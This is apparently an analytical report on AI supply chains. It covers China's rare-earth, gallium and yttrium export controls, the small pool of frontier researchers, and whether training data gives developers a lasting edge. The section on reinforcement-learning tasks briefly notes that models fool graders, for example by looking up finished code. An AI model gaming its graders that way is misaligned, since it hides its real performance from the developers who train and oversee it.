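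Yttrium has the most direct link to chip production. Etching tools carve patterns into wafers with plasma, an electrically charged gas that eats away exposed material. The plasma also attacks the tool's chamber, and particles that flake off can land on the wafer and ruin chips. Toolmakers therefore coat some chamber parts with yttrium oxide, which resists the plasma. These parts eventually wear out, so factories need a steady supply of new ones. Yttrium also protects the blades of gas turbines from heat, and data-centre developers are already waiting years for turbines.

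Rare-earth magnets are harder to replace in some machines than in others. The moving stages in a lithography machine use motors with rare-earth magnets, and weaker magnets would make it hard to keep the same speed and precision. A server's cooling fan can use an ordinary ferrite magnet if the designer accepts a bigger or less efficient motor.

Gallium and germanium are easier to do without, at least in processors. The most advanced factories grow thin layers of silicon-germanium in their transistors, so Tom's Hardware's *China restrictions on rare earths has caused pricing to double* (2024) slightly overstates the case when it claims that processors and memory use neither metal. But the largest American use of germanium is in optical fibre, according to Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026). Some substitutes also depend on China. Kitco's *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs*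 (2026) reports that indium phosphide is replacing gallium arsenide in some chips, but China refines most of the world's indium too and has put it under export controls.

### Why refining matters more than ore

China mined 68% of the world's rare earths in 2023 but held only about 40% of known reserves. Its control is strongest at the next stage, separating the metals from one another. Rare earths occur mixed together and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the liquid with a solvent that picks up some metals slightly more readily than others. One pass barely changes the mixture, so the refinery repeats the step hundreds of times. China has spent decades learning to do this cheaply. Myanmar, another large source of heavy rare earths, has long sent its ore to China for processing.

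Gallium is an even clearer case, because it is mined only as a by-product. A few alumina refineries extract it from bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 parts of gallium per million. Schnebele estimates that the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, equal to over a thousand years of output at the current 900 tonnes a year.

According to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026), new refineries outside China cost 20% to more than 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. They also have trouble buying equipment. Only one or two specialised suppliers make the equipment for refining gallium to very high purity. Chinese gallium plants could produce 1,600 tonnes a year, far more than they do now, so a newcomer risks a price collapse. A few new plants could be enough to cause one, even without a deliberate price war. Ian Lange, an economist quoted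 in AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*, warned that the market is so small that it would crash.

### The first two steps, 2023 and 2024

In August 2023, ten months after the first American chip controls, China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium. Approval took 30 to 80 days. Chinese exports of germanium metal fell from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 18.8 tonnes in the same months of 2024, and the European price roughly doubled. The United States still tightened its chip controls in October 2023 and extended them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

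China responded to the memory controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues had modelled a ban on the first two for the USGS in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*. They forecast that a total ban would raise the price of gallium by more than 150% and germanium by 26%, according to Laser Focus World's *Germanium and gallium supply chain disruption escalates for US*. The gallium forecast was roughly right. By March 2026 gallium cost about $2,100 a kilogram, up 123% since the start of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip material prices double* (2026), although war in the Middle East had also disrupted aluminium production. The germanium forecast was much too low, since the average price doubled from $1,991 a kilogram in 2024 to $4,100 in 2025.

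Yet the United States imported more gallium during China's export ban than before it. Imports rose from 11 tonnes in 2024 to an estimated 25 tonnes in 2025, and the average price rose only about 30%. Supply from third countries explains most of this. From 2021 to 2024, only 18% of American gallium metal came directly from China, while Canada, Japan and Germany supplied 66%. Germany stopped primary production in 2016 and Japan produces only about 3 tonnes a year, so much of the metal they sold must have come from China or from recycled scrap. Investing News Network's *Gallium, Rare Earths in Focus as US Scrambles to Break China's Grip* reports that some American buyers got gallium through third countries during the ban.

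Germanium was harder to get. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, to 7 tonnes. Imports of germanium dioxide, mostly from Belgium and Canada, rose from 11 to 17 tonnes, so the combined total fell by a quarter. Lens makers and defence suppliers paid much more, but the ban did not win a concession from Washington either.

### Rare earths and the retreat of 2025

In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences to export seven medium and heavy rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, to any country. Applicants had to name the final user, which made it harder to route supplies through a third country.

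This time, some carmakers quickly ran short of magnets and cut or paused production. Washington accused Beijing of approving exports too slowly and, in late May, halted sales of chip-design software to China. It allowed the sales again in early July as part of a deal in which China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports, the first time that Chinese minerals had helped to undo an American chip control.

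On 9 October 2025 Beijing went much further, adding five more rare earths and claiming authority over magnets and certain other products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A $500 magnet assembly made in Germany would need a Chinese licence if it contained 50 cents' worth of Chinese rare earths. The rule worked much like the American foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Chipmakers still suffering from rare earth shortages, says report* (2026) describes the rule's special scrutiny of materials for logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, a category that includes every leading AI processor.

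The IEA estimates that the full October controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, in cars, electronics, defence and energy. That figure is the value of the goods that depend on the materials. It is an upper limit on the damage because companies would ration what they had and switch materials where they could.

The wider rule never took full effect. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and in November China suspended the new controls for a year, along with the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States cut tariffs and suspended a recent rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by Chinese firms already on it. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits China's export controls with helping to pressure Washington to back down. The April licensing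 rules stayed in force, but Beijing began issuing general licences to selected exporters, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026).

### Yttrium after the truce

The truce did little for buyers of yttrium. In the eight months after the April controls, China sent 17 tonnes of yttrium products to the United States, compared with 333 tonnes in the eight months before. Reuters' *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce* found two North American coating companies that had paused production, one of which was turning away smaller customers. Shipments of yttrium oxide to the United States recovered to about 60 tonnes in March 2026, then fell to zero in May and June. According to 王, even Chinese suppliers with licences hesitated to ship because they feared the goods would end up with a prohibited user.

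Japan fared worse, and the truce between Washington and Beijing doesn't cover it. Japan received 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide from China in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. Purchases from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere replaced only part of this, and total imports fell by about 70%. In November 2026 yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China, a 125-fold gap that barely existed before the controls (Kern, *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*, 2026). Gallium cost 12 times as much abroad as in China, and dysprosium about 20 times. Some of the rise in heavy rare-earth prices came from American customers stocking up before January 2027, when the Pentagon will stop buying magnets that contain Chinese material (Investing News Network, *Rare Earths in 2026*, 2026).

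Reuters reported early in 2026 that the shortages had not yet reduced chip output, and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in November that its production was unaffected. Accelerator makers were short of memory because there were too few memory factories, not because those factories lacked minerals.

That could change if shortages last. In October the Financial Times reported that Japan could run short of yttrium within months, and that this might disrupt chipmaking. Japan's industry minister denied it, but the government keeps the size of its reserves secret. Even traders don't know how much yttrium is held outside China. *The world is running out of yttrium* (Jacobs) reports that industry estimates in late 2025 ranged from one to twelve months of consumption. So although Kioxia's output is good evidence that customers had prepared, it is only weak evidence that factories could do without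 Chinese yttrium for long.

### A truce with two expiry dates

On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause on its October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027. A week later the United States issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between Trump and Xi and threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November, after the two leaders had met in Shenzhen, China extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January.

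Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026) that all of these metals still require licenses and that a separate ban on sales to American military users remains in place. The two-month extension could mean that Beijing is reluctant to reopen the dispute over minerals, or that it wants to keep the threat for the next round of talks, since Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The day after China's announcement, Washington unveiled plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

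### Transformers and batteries

China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion battery cells, and almost all of the iron-phosphate cells common in grid storage. Data centres use batteries for backup, to smooth sudden swings in a training cluster's demand, and to draw less from the grid at peak times. South Korean and Japanese companies make cells too, but many of them rely on Chinese graphite. The October 2025 package also covered cathode materials, graphite anodes and the machines that make batteries. The IEA estimates that a complete halt in trade in battery-grade graphite would put more than $300 billion a year of production outside China at risk.

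By rough estimates, China accounts for around 60% of global transformer manufacturing, much of it for its own grid. American buyers import most of their large transformers, but mainly from countries such as Mexico and South Korea, so a Chinese embargo would hurt them indirectly. Utilities in Europe, the Gulf and elsewhere that had lost Chinese supplies would compete for transformers from the same factories, and waits are already years long.

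China would gain less from withholding electrical equipment than from withholding metals. Transformers last for decades, so an embargo would delay new data centres but not affect existing ones. Developers short of batteries could use diesel generators for backup. China would also lose sales in industries that employ many people, whereas its exports of gallium metal averaged only about $10 million a year from 2020 to 2023.

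### What weakens the mineral threat

These markets are so small that China loses little revenue by withholding exports, but importers can also stockpile the minerals cheaply. American companies reported using 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025. At the March 2026 price, a year's supply would cost about $40 million, roughly what the four largest American chip designers spent on chip components every seven hours in 2025. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials for all countries outside the dominant supplier would have a net cost of less than $900 million a year. But American gallium users held only 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, about nine weeks' consumption, even after a Chinese ban of about eleven months. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals, according to *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*.

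Each time China threatens to restrict exports, it also encourages other governments to fund its competitors. Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, although they have spent much less than they promised. Rare earths are the main refined metals in which China's share fell slightly in 2025. A customer that has paid to qualify a new supplier has little reason to switch back when the restrictions ease. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research on the 2018–19 trade war that found American companies took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier.

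China has tried to slow new producers abroad. Its controls cover refining technology and equipment as well as metals, and by June 2026 it had placed new restrictions on MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the two companies central to American supply plans, according to S&P Global (2026). Reuters calculates that, even with the projects announced so far, buyers outside China would still get 65% of their gallium from China in 2030.

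The controls can also hurt Chinese factories. The Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into coating material for chipmaking tools in Fukuoka, and sell it back to Chinese customers. In August 2026 its president said the company no longer had enough yttrium to export any to China.

### Minerals against chips

The United States can stop China from buying new accelerators, the machines to make them and the software to design them. Losing rented chips would affect China immediately, while a ban on new ones would take longer to have an effect. The restrictions are fairly well targeted, since few industries outside AI need the most powerful accelerators.

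China can stop production in a wide range of industries by withholding minerals, and shortages would begin within weeks or months, depending on stocks. They would first affect makers of cars, jet engines and other products that use a lot of magnets or coatings. To reduce the output of American companies' AI chips, Beijing would have to cut off the factories and toolmakers of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan for long enough to exhaust their reserves. Such an embargo would probably work eventually, but it could provoke all three to retaliate together, and they sell China the ordinary processors, memory and equipment that its electronics industry needs.

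Mineral controls have affected AI mainly through bargaining. Beijing threatens supplies to American carmakers and defence companies, and Washington makes concessions on chips or tariffs to protect them. This worked in 2025, when magnet shortages stopped car factories, but not in 2023 or 2024, when the controls mainly hurt makers of lenses and other specialised parts. The prospect of a summit in Shenzhen also did not stop the November 2026 chip rule. Under that rule, overseas data centres already serving Chinese companies need American licences by 17 February 2027. Both of China's pauses on mineral controls expire before then, so Beijing can still make the supply of minerals depend on how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

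## Can a state or firm corner the researchers?

China had 52,000 AI researchers in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015, according to Zhang (2025). Very few of them have trained a frontier model, and people who have are scarce because much of what they know about it isn't written down.

Experiments on small models can't settle every decision about a large one, since a method that helps a small model may fail at full size. During training, the model's error may suddenly jump (a "loss spike"), and the team has to decide whether to wait for the model to recover or go back to a saved copy and lose the work done since. DeepSeek's engineers wrote that they never had to go back while training their V3 model. A paper like theirs can give the settings that worked, but newcomers also need to know what failed, which they usually learn from colleagues who saw it happen.

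Nobody has published a reliable count of frontier AI researchers. Company headcounts are far too broad, since Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's openings and 28% of OpenAI's. Author lists on technical papers are a better guide. DeepSeek credited 148 people with research and engineering on V3, and 31 people appear on all of its first five papers. It named 18 core contributors to its reasoning model, R1. OpenAI listed 265 authors for o1, a similar model.

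If 15 to 20 organisations train models near the frontier, and each has 150 to 300 people with hands-on experience, including 18 to 31 who lead the work, then the world has about 2,250 to 6,000 experienced people, of whom 270 to 620 are leaders. These are rough numbers. Google has credited more than 1,000 people on a single Gemini report, so the number of experienced people may be higher.

### Where top researchers work

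Most estimates of where the best researchers work are based on papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For its Global AI Talent Tracker, the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, looked up where 675 researchers with papers accepted in 2019 had studied and worked. It counted the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin, and repeated the study for 2022. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives both sets of results. The 2025 figures are from The Economist, as reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

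| Year | Researchers from China | Working in the United States | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | nearly half | 42% | 28% |
| 2025 | 50% | not given | about 37% |

Much of China's gain comes from graduates who never leave. The share of authors with a Chinese first degree who worked in China rose from 37% in 2019 to nearly 70% in 2025.

Head counts, including those based on conference papers, are only a rough guide to who can build a frontier model. American companies now keep many of their best methods secret, while most leading Chinese developers publish, so these figures probably overstate China's share of experienced people.

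Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also used the tracker to follow individuals. Of the 675 authors, 100 came from China and were working in the United States in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. That is a loss of about 2.3% a year, despite visa delays and criminal cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. But even with retention this high, the United States lost Yang Zhilin, who moved to China and founded a rival laboratory, Moonshot, in 2023.

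### Who built DeepSeek's models

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of the 201 whose affiliations they found, 111 (55%) had only ever studied or worked in China. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, most of them for just one year. In an update covering seven papers and 356 people, the Hoover Institution (2026) put the share who had only studied or worked in China at 53.5%.

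Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States trains researchers but fails to keep them, which their data can't show. They looked only at people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, so it is unsurprising that most of those with foreign experience had ended up in China. Sheehan and Zhuang started from people in the United States and found that few left.

The stronger finding is that a Chinese company can staff a frontier laboratory mostly with people trained at home. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further and calls DeepSeek's team "entirely educated in China", but about a quarter of the group had American ties. That share may be too high, because the American institutions in the data include a children's hospital and the copyright-licensing group Creative Commons, which suggests that OpenAlex confused some of DeepSeek's staff with other people of the same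 name. But OpenAlex would also miss anyone who studied abroad without publishing.

### What companies pay

American companies have competed fiercely for leading researchers since 2025. Neuron Makers' *The Talent War*, an unsigned web page, cites reported offers of more than $100 million. Toby Walsh, an AI professor quoted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, describes salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions. Neither source documents a contract, and packages this large usually include shares earned over several years.

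Very large pay offers to researchers make sense for a company with a lot of chips. A one-gigawatt site costs about $8 billion a year in depreciation, so a researcher whose ideas make it 1% more productive adds about $80 million worth of computing a year. The same person would be worth a tenth as much to a company with a tenth of the chips, so the companies with the most compute can usually afford the highest bids.

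Researchers do move between laboratories. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) lists 33 publicly reported moves by 31 people among five American and British laboratories up to 27 August 2026, and the true number is probably much higher. Companies also recruit groups of people through deals with other firms. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's chief AI officer.

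Others leave to start their own companies. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in April 2025 although it had no product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab and raised $2 billion, according to the recruitment firm Odgers. In January 2026 two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI.

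### Ways to keep people

A government can refuse a researcher a visa. This gives the United States some power, because nearly half of its PhD graduates in AI-related fields are not citizens, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new petitions to bring in workers from abroad on H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. A company offering someone $100 million can easily afford that fee, but a university often can't. Visa rules also can't make anyone stay. The Hoover Institution warns that limits on Chinese students could speed up China's own training of researchers.

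China can stop people from leaving. In 2026 it began requiring some AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad (The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Officials choose them by their importance to the country, regardless of rank. By September, some executives' spouses and children needed approval too (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Separate rules in force since 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

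These limits are the strongest hold any government has on AI researchers, but they discourage the people China wants to attract. A Chinese researcher in California must now consider that moving home may be, as Walsh puts it, a "one way" journey. Ambitious graduates may also leave earlier, before officials consider them important.

Companies can use non-compete clauses, which bar a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, enforces almost none of them. English courts enforce reasonable ones, and Chinese law allows up to two years if the employer pays compensation. The forecasting company FutureSearch expects clauses of 6 to 12 months to slow hiring by new laboratories, and much of what a person knows goes out of date in that time.

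Secrecy agreements last longer but cover less. A company can sue someone who takes its files or reveals a specific secret, but it can't stop a former employee from using general skill, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. When a researcher moves, the new employer gains that skill, and the old one still has the colleagues who learned alongside them.

Without using any of these tools, a company that hired all 270 to 620 leaders at $100 million a year each would spend $27 billion to $62 billion a year, about as much as the write-offs on three to eight one-gigawatt sites. The richest technology companies could afford it, but each hire would raise the price of the next. Beijing would stop many of the Chinese leaders from going, and others would refuse because they disliked the company or did not want to move. The thousands of experienced people who worked under the leaders would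 take their places. The company would also have to keep persuading the researchers it hired to stay and work hard, whereas it can buy a chip once and use it for years.

### Skilled people with few chips, and the reverse

If talent alone decided who led, Chinese developers should have caught up completely by now. They have come close. Fortune (2026) reports, from Stanford University's AI Index, that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on Arena, a ranking in which users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a lead of *d* points means that users prefer the leader in this share of comparisons:

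1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 39-point lead in Arena ratings means the leading model should win 56% of head-to-head comparisons. The United States' lead of more than 300 points in May 2023 implied a win rate of about 85%. Fortune describes the 2026 lead as 2.7%, but that percentage means little because the rating scale has no natural zero. Arena may also understate the gap on the hardest tasks, since users often ask ordinary questions.

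Chinese developers got this close with far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Skill, perhaps helped by distillation, has made up for some of the chip shortage, but no Chinese developer has taken the lead.

Chips aren't enough without the right people either. Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic probably had little more than 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 5% of the world's stock, but its model topped the Arena ranking in March 2026. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, even though few companies had more chips. Within months, Meta made a deal with Scale AI and huge offers to researchers. Poor management decisions could explain Llama 4's problems as well as a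 lack of talent could, but Meta's leaders evidently thought they needed different people.

New laboratories founded by famous researchers may have the talent but lack the money. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) warns that even the smartest approach will fail without billions of dollars. Most of that money would go on compute. Among American companies, which can all buy chips, differences between research teams probably explain much of why some are ahead. They explain less of the gap between the United States and China, because China has many skilled people but is short of chips.

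### When researchers use their own leverage

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had the money and chips they needed to continue their work.

Employees who want the whole industry to slow down have less leverage. According to Axios, Anthropic's founding also stemmed from disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models. Its founders left OpenAI and created another frontier developer, which increased competition. The employees who signed a letter in July 2026 on pacing AI development have the same problem, since moving to a rival would not slow the industry.

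The 20 or 30 leaders of a training team could delay their company's next model by refusing to work on it. Some expensive chips would then sit idle, although the company could use many of them to serve customers. Slowing the whole industry would require leading researchers at nearly every developer to refuse at the same time, including those in China, where a public protest would be dangerous. A researcher who resigns alone, as some did in 2026, can draw attention to a risk but loses any say in what the company does next. The remaining researchers usually know enough to continue the work, and AI systems are beginning to do some of it.

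## Does control of training data give a lasting hold?

Frontier developers now use at least six kinds of data, which differ in how scarce they are and in who could refuse to supply them. Kai-Fu Lee treated data as roughly one thing when he argued in 2018 that its quantity would decide who won in AI.

| Kind of data | Who holds it | What a developer can do if refused |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who has copied it | Use older copies of the web |
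| Licensed archives, such as newspapers and databases | Publishers | Find the same facts elsewhere |
| Answers and ratings written by experts | Brokers and the experts themselves | Try another broker, or hire directly |
| Reinforcement-learning environments (tasks with automatic checks) | Small specialist firms and AI developers | Build similar tasks |
| Records of people's work with AI | The company that runs the service | Pay testers, or launch its own product |
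| Machine-generated data | Anyone with a good model and chips | Use an open-weight model |

Records of use are the strongest candidate for a lasting hold, because the company that collects them never has to publish or sell them.

### The forecast that text would run out

In October 2022 the largest language datasets held about 2 trillion words and were doubling roughly every 16 months. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the world's stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages, was about 9 trillion words and grew only 4% to 5% a year. Datasets would reach that size after a little over two doublings, or about three years, so the paper expected developers to run out of high-quality text before 2026.

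In 2024 Epoch AI pushed back its forecast of when AI developers will run out of new text to train on. Researchers had learned to get more out of the text they had, sometimes by training on the same sources several times (Fortune, 2024). The new estimate covered all public text good enough for training, which Epoch AI put at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Its median forecast for when developers will have used all of it became 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

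How much text a training run needs depends on its computing budget. Training takes about 6 calculations per token for each of the model's weights, and a given budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens per weight. A run on *D* tokens therefore has *D*/20 weights and takes 6 × *D* × *D*/20 calculations. Solving for *D*, a run of *C* calculations needs

*D* = √(20*C*/6) tokens

For a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the formula gives about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. Using the whole stock would take 270 times as much computing. Developers often train smaller models on more text than the formula gives, because small models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the shortage would arrive about a year earlier if developers used five times as many tokens per weight.

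Chips ran short before training text did. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pre-training to the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models and to a lack of accelerators, since a run of 10²⁷ calculations would need at least 200,000 of them. Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvements from post-training alone.

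A shortage of high-quality web text may still have slowed progress in 2025. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it did, but that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, kept up the overall pace. This is hard to check because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been with more text.

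Private text would help less than its volume suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but that using all this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Much of it is low quality, training on it would violate users' privacy, and its ownership is split among several companies. Even Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, can't read most WhatsApp messages because they are encrypted.

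### Publishers and the courts

Website owners can block crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which by its own count handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Blocking works only against crawlers that Cloudflare can recognise. It also doesn't affect copies that developers already have, so it hurts newcomers more than established developers.

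Publishers have also sold access. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year under a 2024 deal, and Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Both sums are tiny compared with the cost of a large AI data centre.

American courts are still deciding whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that fair use, an exception to copyright, covered Anthropic's training on books and its scanning of print books it had bought. He did not excuse the copies it had downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement cost as much as the computing for three frontier training runs, but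 it covers only past conduct, and Anthropic kept its lead in the meantime. Two days after the first ruling, another California judge ruled for Meta but warned that copying books to train AI without permission will often be illegal.

The only appeals court to decide the question so far ruled the other way. Thomson Reuters had refused to license its Westlaw legal database to ROSS Intelligence, a startup building a rival search tool. ROSS obtained material derived from Westlaw's case summaries through a third party and trained on it. On 29 September 2026 the court held that this was not fair use. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that the judges counted harm to a potential market for licensing training data, so each licence sold gives publishers better evidence that such a market exists. But the court also noted that ROSS didn't need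 the summaries, because the judicial opinions were free, and it treated generative AI as a separate question that it did not decide.

OpenAI and Microsoft asked a New York court in September 2026 to rule that their training was fair use. If they lose, they may have to pay thousands of publishers. But no single publisher owns enough text to hold back a frontier model, and an American ruling would have little effect on a Chinese company training in China.

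### Experts for hire

Web text contains few step-by-step records of a lawyer or banker doing a difficult job, so developers pay for them. Brokers such as Mercor and Surge recruit professionals to write questions, reference answers and rubrics, the criteria used to grade a model's work. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November.

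Meta's 2025 deal with Scale AI inadvertently tested whether one company could corner this supply. Scale had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024 and worked for all the leading American developers. After the deal, several of them mostly stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were requesting. Surge, Mercor and others took over the work, and there is no sign that any laboratory fell behind as a result. OpenAI has since been building its own data team.

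Chinese developers can buy from the same brokers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Zhipu and that its environments contributed a lot to their models, although neither company has confirmed this. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Washington could try to ban these sales, but Chinese venture capital firms are already funding local competitors, and China has plenty of lawyers, doctors and programmers for them to hire.

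### Tasks with automatic checks

A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated workplace where a model can practise, such as a copy of a shopping website, a spreadsheet program or a folder of code. Each task has a grader, usually a program, that scores the result. Training then reinforces whatever the model did in its successful attempts.

Developers can build coding tasks from public code. SWE-rebench, a public project, started with 450,000 proposed changes to software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and looked for those that came with tests. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the human programmer's fix and every test that had failed passed after it. That left 21,336 tasks, about 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

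Other tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each, according to Barber and Denain, who consulted 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. At those prices, buying as many tasks as DeepSeek used would cost $5 million to $49 million. Mechanize, an environment maker, estimates that the computing needed to train on a task costs $2,400, which comes to about $59 million for the same number of tasks. As for environments, a copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's research computing for 2026 was projected to cost about $19 billion.

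A developer can pay four to five times the normal price for exclusive use of a training task, but a rival can commission a similar one. More than 35 companies sell training environments, and most have fewer than 20 employees. The market may consolidate, since Mercor is buying the environment maker Deeptune, according to Futurum's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training*.

A hoard of tasks also goes stale. The model learns by comparing attempts, so it learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

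1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, it has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so the task is hard but usable for training. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, its developer may drop the task and look for harder ones. Website replicas stay useful for longer, but the tasks that run on them need constant replacement.

The ability to keep making good tasks is scarcer. Models find ways to fool graders, for example by looking up the finished code. The people Barber and Denain consulted said that supervising task writers and checking their work was harder than finding them. A company with a well-run data team has an advantage, but that advantage depends on people who can leave.

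### What users teach a model

At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the company that runs the agent can record the request, each change the agent made and whether the programmer kept the result. That record is nearly a finished training task, based on real work that a broker might never have thought to commission. Better models then attract more users, who produce more records. Marciniak lists this feedback among the sources of Big Tech's power but doesn't measure it.

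The best evidence that control of training data matters comes from the coding companies Cursor and Windsurf. Kourabi and Patel say that user data let the two companies post-train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. Usage data can therefore partly make up for having less money. But large laboratories might still match these companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their own coding agents.

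*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a more complete version of the loop. After each release of a chatbot, its developers logged millions of conversations, selected and labelled the useful ones, and trained the next version on them. But they wanted to make the chatbot more engaging, and users' reactions are a much better guide to engagement than to whether a proof is correct.

A company can also have many users without learning much from them. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use Docs, Sheets and Gmail, but Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that training Gemini on this behaviour was still a matter of "time and politics". Meta has billions of users, but Llama 4 disappointed.

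For common requests, the benefit of extra users shrinks quickly. Suppose a developer asks people which of two model versions gives the better answer. With *n* ratings, the standard error of the share who prefer one version is about 0.5/√*n*, or half a percentage point for 10,000 ratings. A company with a hundred times as many ratings gets ten times the precision, but this rarely changes which version it releases.

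Scale could give a lasting advantage on rare problems. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a company with a billion conversations sees it about 1,000 times, and a company with 10 million sees it about ten times. The smaller company could commission 1,000 similar tasks for $200,000 to $2 million, but it first has to know that the failure matters. Shared suppliers may narrow even this gap. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) says that Mercor, which he runs, uses what it learns from AI laboratories to serve other businesses better, and vice versa.

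### Catching up without the users

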